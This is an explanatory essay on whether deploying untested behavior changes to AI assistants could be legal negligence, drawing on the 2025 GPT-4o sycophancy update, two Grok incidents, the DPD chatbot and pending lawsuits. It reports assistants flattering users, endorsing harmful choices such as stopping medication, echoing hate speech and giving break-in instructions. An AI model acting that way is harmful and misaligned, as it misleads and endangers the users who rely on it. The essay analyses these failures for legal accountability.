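# Whether Deploying Untested Behavior Changes to AI Assistants Could Be Legal Negligence

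## How AI assistants are changed, and what negligence means in law

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Grok, is a product that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to write replies. Companies keep changing their assistants after release. They rewrite the model's instructions, train it further or alter the software around it, and sometimes they release the change without testing the behavior it affects. If a user is then harmed, a court may have to decide whether the company was negligent, meaning that it injured someone by failing to take reasonable care.

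Some lawyers and scholars hold that ordinary negligence law already covers deploying untested behavior changes to AI assistants. Others reply that failing to run a test is not careless in itself, that product liability law fits better, or that legislatures should pass laws requiring testing. Most of the lawsuits so far are American, and US negligence law is mainly state law that judges have developed case by case, so whether a developer was negligent may depend on the state.

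### Changing an assistant after release

The simplest change is an edit to the system prompt, the instructions that an assistant receives before the user's message. The prompt uses ordinary sentences to set things such as tone, length and forbidden subjects. The company stores it on its servers and sends it to the model anew in every conversation, so an edit can reach every user within minutes without anyone installing anything. Most users will never know that the text changed.

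Fine-tuning alters the model itself through further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update to its GPT-4o model, describes two steps. In the first, engineers train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can represent correctness, helpfulness, safety or whether users like the answer, and the weight engineers give each one shapes the model's resulting behavior.

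A fine-tuned model usually takes longer to reach all users than an edited system prompt. OpenAI began releasing its April 2025 update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. To undo the effects quickly, its staff edited the system prompt late on Sunday night. The rollback to the previous version started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Companies can also change the code around the model. This code determines which version of the system prompt the model receives, how much of the earlier conversation, which stored facts about the user, and which outside documents or posts. An edit to the code can restore an abandoned instruction or drop a safety instruction from long conversations, even if the model and the wording of the prompt stay the same. Like a prompt edit, such a change can take effect for everyone in minutes. xAI, the company behind Grok, blamed a change of this kind for a series of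 offensive answers from Grok in July 2025.

A small edit to an AI assistant can have effects that the person making it never considered. Suppose users have complained that an assistant lectures them, and an employee adds a sentence to its system prompt telling it to be warm and support the user's decisions. The employee is thinking of people who want to leave a dull job or learn the drums. A woman with epilepsy then tells the assistant that she has had no seizures for a year and plans to stop taking her medicine. The assistant congratulates her on trusting her own body. She stops taking it, has a seizure on the stairs and fractures her skull.

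In this invented case, nobody wrote an instruction about medicine. The model used a general instruction in a situation the writer had not anticipated, and the same instruction applied to every other conversation at the time. Rare situations come up often when an assistant has many users. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 of them mentioned a plan to stop a treatment in a given week, that would be 5,000 people.

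Training can go wrong in a similar way. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. An engineer cannot see such an effect by inspecting the change itself, so the practical way to find it is to run the changed assistant and read its answers.

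### Behavioral tests, and four ways to go without one

A behavioral test checks, before release, how the changed assistant responds to chosen or sampled conversations. In the epilepsy case, a tester might write twenty messages from imaginary patients who want to stop their treatment, then read the assistant's replies.

In the review process that OpenAI described in 2025, staff ran the new model against large sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced employees talked to it and judged whether it felt right. Safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Finally, the company gave the model to a small number of real users and compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use. That last step is a weak check on the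 answer about epilepsy medicine because it measures approval, and the woman might well have given the reply a thumbs-up.

When a harmful change has gone out, the testing behind it will usually fit one of four descriptions, which are easiest to see in the invented case:

- No test. The company has no routine for checking prompt edits, and the employee simply publishes the new sentence.
- A bypassed test. The company has a routine, which includes conversations about medicine, but the employee publishes the sentence without going through it.
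- A test that did not cover the harmful behavior. The company runs its usual checks and the assistant passes, but no test conversation involves a patient who wants to stop treatment.
- An overridden warning. A tester reports that the assistant is cheering patients on as they give up their medicine, and managers release the change anyway.

A change counts as untested if nobody ran a behavioral test for the conduct that later caused harm, even if the company ran other tests. If a test gave a clear warning of that conduct and the company released the change anyway, the change was tested, and the company's fault was releasing it despite the warning. Some cases are harder to classify because the warning was vague or concerned behavior that was only similar to the conduct that caused harm.

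These differences affect how hard it is to prove negligence. If an employee bypassed an existing test, the company can hardly argue that nobody in its position would have thought of testing. It also can't easily avoid liability by blaming the employee, since employers share liability for negligent acts within the scope of the job. Negligence is harder to prove when the tests didn't cover the kind of conversation that led to the injury, because the injured person has to show that a careful company would have anticipated it among the countless kinds users have.

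### The elements of negligence

Negligence belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which a court can award compensation. A plaintiff has to prove four or five elements, depending on how one divides them (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. In the invented case, the woman with epilepsy is the plaintiff and the company that offers the assistant is the defendant.

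She must first show that the company owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a given class of people in a given way. For physical harm this duty is very broad. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), it extends to everyone whom a company's activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The company owes her a duty because careless instructions would foreseeably endanger users like her. Defendants seldom contest this element, but they have more room to do so when one person uses the assistant and another gets hurt. For example, a different woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI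 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires of someone who owes a duty. The usual standard is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the circumstances, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant met it. Choi notes that a developer could not excuse itself by claiming it didn't know about a commonly used technique, or by showing that the whole industry was equally lax. But a reasonable developer does not have to adopt new research that is not yet established in practice. Courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it would have removed. The company breached its duty if a reasonably careful company would have tried some conversations about health before telling an assistant to support whatever users decide.

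Factual cause means that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's careless conduct. The woman must show that proper care would have led the company to catch or withhold the new sentence, and that she would then have kept taking her medicine. This is harder to show than the cause of an injury in a self-driving car crash, where the machine plainly did the damage, because here a human decision came between the assistant's answer and the injury.

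Courts also limit the scope of liability, which older cases and many current ones call proximate cause. A defendant is not liable for harm that was too remote or unforeseeable. Endorsing a decision to stop epilepsy medicine is careless because it risks a seizure, so the woman's fractured skull falls within the scope of liability. It would fall outside if a loose roof tile had struck her on her way to return the unused tablets. Choi is not persuaded that the model's unpredictability would break the chain of causation, because only the general nature of an injury must be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, and because a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for doing so.

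The last element is damage, an actual injury of a kind the law recognizes. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard cases, and medical bills and lost wages count when they result from such harm. Emotional distress or financial loss alone often does not count. The woman's fractured skull qualifies, but the other users who received the same bad answer and kept taking their tablets have no negligence claim because they were not harmed. An untested change that injures nobody therefore cannot support a negligence suit.

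Real complaints have alleged similar facts. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

### Gross negligence and strict liability

A defendant can commit ordinary negligence without a bad motive and without noticing any danger. Gross negligence is a much more serious lack of care, which Choi describes as a "failure to use even slight care." The distinction matters because users accept terms of service, and a contract term that excuses ordinary negligence often cannot excuse gross negligence. If the company failed to think of patients, the woman has a case of ordinary negligence at most. If managers read transcripts in which the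 assistant praised people for giving up their epilepsy medicine, and still released it that afternoon, she could plausibly argue for gross negligence.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. It applies to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are reluctant to add others. It also applies, in part, to defective products. Under strict liability, the woman would present evidence about the assistant and its answer, and the company could not escape liability by proving that it had tested with great care. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because much of modern product liability law has moved back toward a reasonableness standard, especially in claims of defective design.

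Plaintiffs can plead several legal theories in the same suit. *Raine*, one of the suits over ChatGPT and suicide, includes a claim for strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists negligence and wrongful death among the other claims that families have brought in such cases. A ruling for a plaintiff may therefore rest on a theory that has little to do with whether the company was careful.

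### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Newspaper headlines about a company "losing" in court often describe a very early step. A motion to dismiss, which California calls a demurrer, is a request to end a case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not make the defendant liable. The judge hears no evidence. In the epilepsy case, the judge would assume that the new sentence produced the assistant's answer and that the answer led the woman to stop her medicine. If the judge denies the motion, the plaintiff has described a possible legal wrong and may try to prove it. Some early rulings do not address even whether the plaintiff has described a legal wrong. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* concerns an April 2026 decision in which a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, ruled that the family's other suit in state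 court was not reason enough to dismiss the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

Summary judgment comes later, after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. A judge grants it, ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves no factual dispute that matters. By this point the woman would need proof, perhaps internal messages about the edit and an expert who had run the assistant with and without it. A defendant who wins summary judgment has shown that the plaintiff cannot prove some necessary part of the claim. A denial means that a jury could reasonably find for either side.

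An early case against OpenAI had opposite results at the two stages. Mark Walters sued for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT produced a fabricated legal complaint about him. OpenAI argued that the user who received the text knew it was false, and that its terms of use warned of errors. The judge denied its motion to dismiss in January 2024, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reported. That ruling let the case continue but did not find OpenAI at fault. In May 2025 the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment.

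A verdict is a jury's decision after a trial, based on evidence that both sides could challenge. In a negligence case, it records whether these jurors thought this defendant failed to take reasonable care and caused this injury. The judge then enters a judgment, which is final when it ends the case in that court, although the loser can usually appeal. Even when final, this judgment does not bind other courts, because rules for later cases come from appeal courts' written opinions.

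### No final judgment yet

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have issued a final judgment for either side on whether an untested change to an AI assistant was negligent. The largest group of relevant cases is in San Francisco. A court there coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking. By December 1 the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's legal responsibility was still undecided when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* appeared that day. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of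 the plaintiffs, says the claims concern the design and deployment of GPT-4o. This is much broader than any single update, so even a verdict for the families might not settle whether failing to test an update was negligent.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyzes them together with five private complaints from the same week. The states allege that the company rushed from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing, and Iowa adds a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states' main allegation, however, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and a court could decide that without ruling on how much testing reasonable care requires.

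Many of the private claims may never produce a ruling on the point. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, has already settled litigation against it, and a settlement does not set a standard of care for anyone else. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle, and that those that reach final judgment often take several years.

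## Three changes that went wrong, and how each had been tested

No court has yet decided such a case, so most of what outsiders know about how companies test behavior changes comes from the companies themselves. When changes went wrong in 2025, OpenAI and xAI both published explanations within days, written for the public and not under oath. For two of the three incidents, reporters found details the companies had left out.

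### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to change its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI said that for each update, engineers tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The update of April 24 and 25, 2025 combined new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

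Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how OpenAI chose this version, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in A/B tests, which compare versions by giving each to a different group. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

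The April model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions. Some of these concerned behavior, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company knew about the problem, since it already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

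The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch flattery. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, and an answer full of praise breaks no rule about weapons or hacking. When OpenAI explained what had gone wrong, it did not report how the April model had performed on the questions about suicide and health. It had some evaluations for deception and hallucination (confidently inventing facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

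The A/B tests favored the update, but they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used to train the model.

Only the employees who talked to the model by hand noticed a problem, and some of them said its behavior felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It launched the update, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call."

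A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had told colleagues HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal objection, but each puts the update in a different one of the four testing situations. On OpenAI's account, its tests did not cover the harmful behavior, and the only warning was vague. If the team clearly told the people in charge that the model was sycophantic, those people overrode a warning. Even then, the warning may have covered only part of the problem. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and neither account mentions a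 tester who noticed any of that before the launch.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it. The April 25 entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions subtle changes that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users complained right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Staff monitored the update for two days and decided on Sunday to withdraw it. Counting the day the rollback took, some users had it for about five days.

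OpenAI took longer to explain the cause. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the system prompt before and after Sunday night's temporary edit. The old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the system prompt, but the company later confirmed that the vibe line had not caused the problem. OpenAI's first public explanation, on April 29, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not describe the combined effect of several training changes until May 2.

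The rollback may not have removed the problem entirely. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was the late-March update, known internally as GG, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI kept it, partly to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

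OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. Hands-on testing would count for more, and volunteers would sometimes try a model before its release. The company would also announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. (Whether a plaintiff can use later fixes like these as evidence is a separate question.)

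The release notes give a partial view of what followed. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, that was meant to improve the length of answers. It did so less than a week after deployment, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A note from the same month on ChatGPT's voice mode includes known limitations, but a note from January 2026 lists none for a system prompt edit that made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

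### Grok in May 2025

Users of the social network X can ask Grok questions by tagging it in a post. On May 14, 2025, people who asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented xAI's code review process for prompt changes.

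The company did not name the person, publish the wording or explain how the edit got past review. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received the South African answer. In a report carried by Newsday (2025), she said someone had apparently hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

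xAI reversed the edit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, but its statement gave no end time. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the off-topic replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them.

This incident comes closest to a bypassed test, but the process that the employee bypassed may not have included a behavioral test at all. A code reviewer may only read a proposed edit before approving or rejecting it, and xAI did not say whether its reviewers also ran the changed assistant. A reviewer could have spotted an unwanted political instruction by reading the edit, but would probably have had to ask Grok about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, to find out that the political topic would come up in those conversations too.

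It was also the second such edit in three months. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that in February an employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users, who could read the system prompt, found the line, and xAI removed it. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working as it should, but in May someone could still change the prompt without approval.

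After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Grok in July 2025

The next failure came from a change to the code surrounding the prompt, and the new checks on prompt edits did not prevent it. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok account on X. The update unexpectedly added abandoned instructions to the ones Grok was using. A Dutch website, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's technical explanation, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes much of it.

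On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." It also gave a user detailed instructions for breaking into the house of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, as Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, reported. xAI's staff noticed bad responses that morning and began to investigate. They ran ablations, experiments that remove or alter parts of a system to find out which ones matter, and identified three lines in the restored instructions:

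- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering.
- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a hostile thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The second line resembles the "vibe" instruction that OpenAI had said did not cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. Similar wording can evidently do little harm in one assistant and a great deal in another, so developers can judge an instruction's effects much better by running the assistant with it than by reading it.

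xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 PM on July 8, some 16 hours after the update. People could still use Grok in private chats, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, noted. The company deleted the restored instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off to confirm that the fix worked. It also added monitoring and checks before release. Grok resumed posting publicly that Saturday, July 12.

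xAI described a fairly thorough testing routine. Before connecting a new model to the Grok account, staff test the model alone. They then test the whole system, including the system prompt, against the kinds of people who use X, and try to provoke bad answers. But the July 7 update did not involve a new model. xAI wrote that it follows standard test procedures before releasing changes to Grok on X, without saying that anyone had followed them for this one.

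Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, did not settle the matter in a letter to members of the House of Representatives that August. According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, she wrote that the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update and called the incident a bug that had "deviated sharply from the rigorous processes" xAI uses. Another group of lawmakers had asked more specifically, in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), whether xAI had departed from its usual process for the May and July updates and whether there had been any signs of antisemitism before release.

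The July update therefore fits three of the four testing situations. xAI may have had no behavioral test for changes to this code, someone may have skipped the test, or the test may have missed the problem. A missing or skipped test seems more likely, because the routine xAI described should have included some users with extremist views, and staff later traced the behavior to particular lines. None of the company's statements suggests that anyone overrode a warning.

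Another change around the same time complicates xAI's explanation. Saeedy reports that the company had rewritten Grok's public system prompt, and that a version uploaded on July 6 included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line on the night of July 8. According to PolitiFact, the rewritten prompt also included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI did not mention the rewrite in its technical explanation and blamed only the older instructions. Its experiments may have ruled out the new lines as a cause, but it did not publish the results. If the rewrite contributed, an intentional behavior change was part of the cause, and it would matter what xAI had tested before making it.

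### An earlier case at a delivery company

Companies that offer assistants to users, known as deployers, can have the same problem even if AI is not their main business. In January 2024 the parcel company DPD disabled part of its customer service chatbot after it swore at a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, and wrote a poem about how terrible the company was. BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that Beauchamp had coaxed it, at one point asking it to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. One of his posts about the exchange got 800,000 views in 24 hours.

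DPD said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years and that the error followed a system update the day before. Fortune (2024) reported the same explanation. DPD did not say what the update had changed or whether anyone had tried the chatbot afterward, so we cannot tell which of the four situations applied.

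## The case that negligence law already covers untested changes

Negligence law applies to conduct of every kind, so a company that changes an AI assistant already has to take reasonable care not to injure people by doing so. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends this view in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), which discusses foundation models, the general-purpose models inside assistants such as ChatGPT. He argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to their developers today, because it governs any activity that foreseeably puts others at risk of injury. Someone physically injured as a result of an untested change can sue without waiting for a new statute or legal theory.

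Most scholars of AI and tort law have favored approaches other than negligence. Some prefer strict liability or product liability, and others prefer vicarious liability, under which a developer would be liable for its model's wrongs much as an employer is for an employee's. Ramakrishnan observes that much of this work predates foundation models and dealt with narrow systems, such as the software in self-driving cars. Some scholars, including Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, join him in favoring negligence because it can adapt to new problems.

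### Judging the company's conduct

Under negligence law, a jury can ask after every change to an AI assistant whether the company acted with reasonable care, given the risks it should have foreseen. The test is the same even though an assistant's uses are harder to predict than a car's. An assistant may help one person with a tax return and the next with a bereavement, and its instructions may change within a day.

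Ramakrishnan compares two of California's standard jury instructions. In a negligence case, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. In one kind of design defect case, they weigh the risks of a product's design against its benefits, and consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. He then imagines a model with a faultless system prompt and a hidden tendency to behave badly, which the developer missed because it did too little testing. Jurors could discuss the missing tests directly under the negligence instruction, but under the design defect instruction they would have to recast them as a flaw in the design.

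This argument is stronger for some behavior changes than for others. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt is plausibly part of a model's design, so the sentence telling an assistant to support whatever users decide would fit either instruction. Training, however, searches for settings that score well, and nobody chooses them one by one. No engineer at OpenAI designed the combined effect of the April 2025 training changes. It is easier to ask whether the company should have checked for sycophancy than what alternative design it should have used.

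Negligence also covers changes to the material around a model. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks whether a mushroom is edible, and the model answers yes because its developer has connected it to an unreliable reference database. The user eats the mushroom and falls ill. The model may have handled the information sensibly, but the developer could still have been careless in supplying it. A court that asked only whether the model had behaved reasonably would miss the developer's role, and might also miss an edit that restored old instructions to Grok.

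Another advantage of negligence law, in his view, is that courts can consider benefits to people outside the lawsuit. An update might give millions of users better answers about medicine and a few users worse ones. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the bad answers regardless of the benefits, so it might withhold the update. Under negligence law, a court can ask whether the release was reasonable overall. Judges can also stop weak claims early by ruling that the company owed no duty, or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. This flexibility creates uncertainty for engineers, because the case law doesn't set a number of test conversations that is enough.

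### Emotional and financial harm

Ramakrishnan concedes that existing negligence law has two gaps. The first, which he calls the remedial black-hole problem, is that companies usually have no duty to avoid causing emotional distress or financial loss alone, even when their carelessness makes such harm foreseeable.

The exceptions for emotional distress are narrow. A person may recover after watching a close relative die through someone's negligence, or after being in physical danger. A few relationships also create a duty, such as the one between an undertaker and a dead person's family. Courts have rarely extended this duty to sellers and their customers. In a 2011 New Jersey case, vegetarians who unknowingly ate meat could not recover from the restaurant for their distress. Ramakrishnan thinks that, by the same reasoning, a child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot's sexualized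 messages would have no negligence claim under the standard rules.

For financial loss, he relies on *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. Accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate report, and a lender that relied on it could not recover in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. If someone had believed ChatGPT's praise of the soggy cereal cafe in April 2025 and spent their savings opening one, they would have lost only money, so OpenAI would probably have owed them no duty of care, however poor its testing.

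Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty based on the law of intentional torts and crimes. Developers would have to take care not to release models that do things which would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them, such as fraud or the outrageous infliction of emotional distress. This would still be negligence liability rather than strict liability.

He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, partly because users who grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o might have been able to sue under it. A company that discovers a dangerous update should restore the previous version quickly, but a general duty would give it a reason to hesitate, since some users may have grown attached to the new one.

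He gives several arguments for the narrower duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and governments may have held back from regulating them partly because of those promises. Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind common moral views, as they did with privacy. A developer has also made the thing that does the harm, which is a closer connection than an employer has to an employee. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, even though the loss was purely financial. The court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behavior.

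In 2025, Grok gave a user instructions for breaking into Will Stancil's house, which might well be a tort or a crime if a person did it. Under the wider duty, Stancil could argue that xAI had to guard against that behavior, even though nobody broke in. The duty would help the cafe owner much less, because fraud involves deliberate deception, and a model that calls a bad idea promising is usually offering a foolish opinion. Most sycophancy is of this kind, so the duty would not cover much of the financial harm that an untested change like OpenAI's could cause.

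Some courts may find a duty of care without relying on fraud law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's incorrect advice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, explained on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

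The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by relying on a carelessly made false statement. It found Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. Reasonable care required the company to ensure that its statements were accurate and not misleading, whether they came from an ordinary web page or a chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

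*Moffatt* is encouraging for people who lose money because of a company's own assistant. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a small business's customer service model makes an unauthorized offer, and doubts that contract or agency law would hold the business liable. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the business could be liable on another basis, because a business that invites customers to rely on its assistant may owe them care over the accuracy of its answers. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, even in Canada, and the customer in *Moffatt* asked about the company's own fares. A user who asks a general-purpose assistant about a cafe has a weaker claim that the company behind it owes them the same care. The tribunal also did not discuss whether Air Canada had changed or tested the chatbot.

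### Letting a jury infer carelessness

The second gap concerns evidence. An injured user knows what the assistant wrote, but the company has the test results, the record of edits and the employees who can explain them. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs with serious cases will usually find proof of breach eventually, but he worries that the cost of finding it may lower their settlements or stop them from suing. Expert witnesses are a particular problem because many specialists have worked for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or need their cooperation for research.

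He therefore proposes a behavioral malfunction rule. A plaintiff who proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of breach to reach the jury, which could find the company negligent without expert testimony. In a stronger version, the company would lose on breach unless it proved that it had probably taken reasonable care. In either version, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the behavior caused the injury.

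The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." This old doctrine lets jurors infer negligence from an accident of a kind that usually happens because someone was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that a model's behavior could count as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or intentional tort when done by a person, if it violated a clear expectation of safety, or if it went against the developer's specific intentions. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him.

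The woman with epilepsy would have a good argument under this rule. Congratulating her on giving up her medicine is not a crime, but most people would expect a commercial assistant not to do it, and the company surely never wanted it to. The conversation itself could be enough to get her case to a jury, which would give the company a strong practical reason to show what it had tested. If it had run no test conversations about medicine, that would become part of its own account.

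The rule would be especially useful where a company's explanation is incomplete. xAI has not shown whether anyone ran a behavioral test on the July 2025 code change, and DPD never explained what its update had altered. Someone injured by such a change could base their initial case on the output and leave the company to explain what caused it. Something similar happened in *Moffatt*, where Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

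The strength of the inference should depend on how often the assistant misbehaves. When Grok began praising Hitler within a day of a code change, carelessness was a natural explanation. A single terrible answer among hundreds of millions is more ambiguous, because even a well-tested assistant will occasionally produce one. Jurors who saw only that answer could not tell whether a reasonable test would have caught it. The rule is also of little use for mild sycophancy, because people may disagree about whether the assistant malfunctioned.

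Ramakrishnan also considers the objection that negligence suits can force companies to reveal how they handle risk, and that plaintiffs may investigate less if they can win without doing so. He replies that it is unfair to make injured people pay for investigations that benefit everyone else, and that the first plaintiffs against AI developers have looked hard for evidence anyway. He also worries that liability itself discourages companies from investigating their own models. No court is known to have adopted either the malfunction rule or the wider duty for AI developers, so plaintiffs must currently rely on the ordinary rules.

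### *Raine* and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Ramakrishnan cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, among other cases, to show the effort plaintiffs have put into finding evidence. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which Edelson PC filed for his parents, includes negligence counts for defective design and failure to warn, alongside strict liability and other claims. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that update could not have contributed to his death.

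The parents make two kinds of allegation. The first is about testing before GPT-4o launched on May 13, 2024. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch up to beat a Google event by one day, and compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time to look for dangerous behavior.

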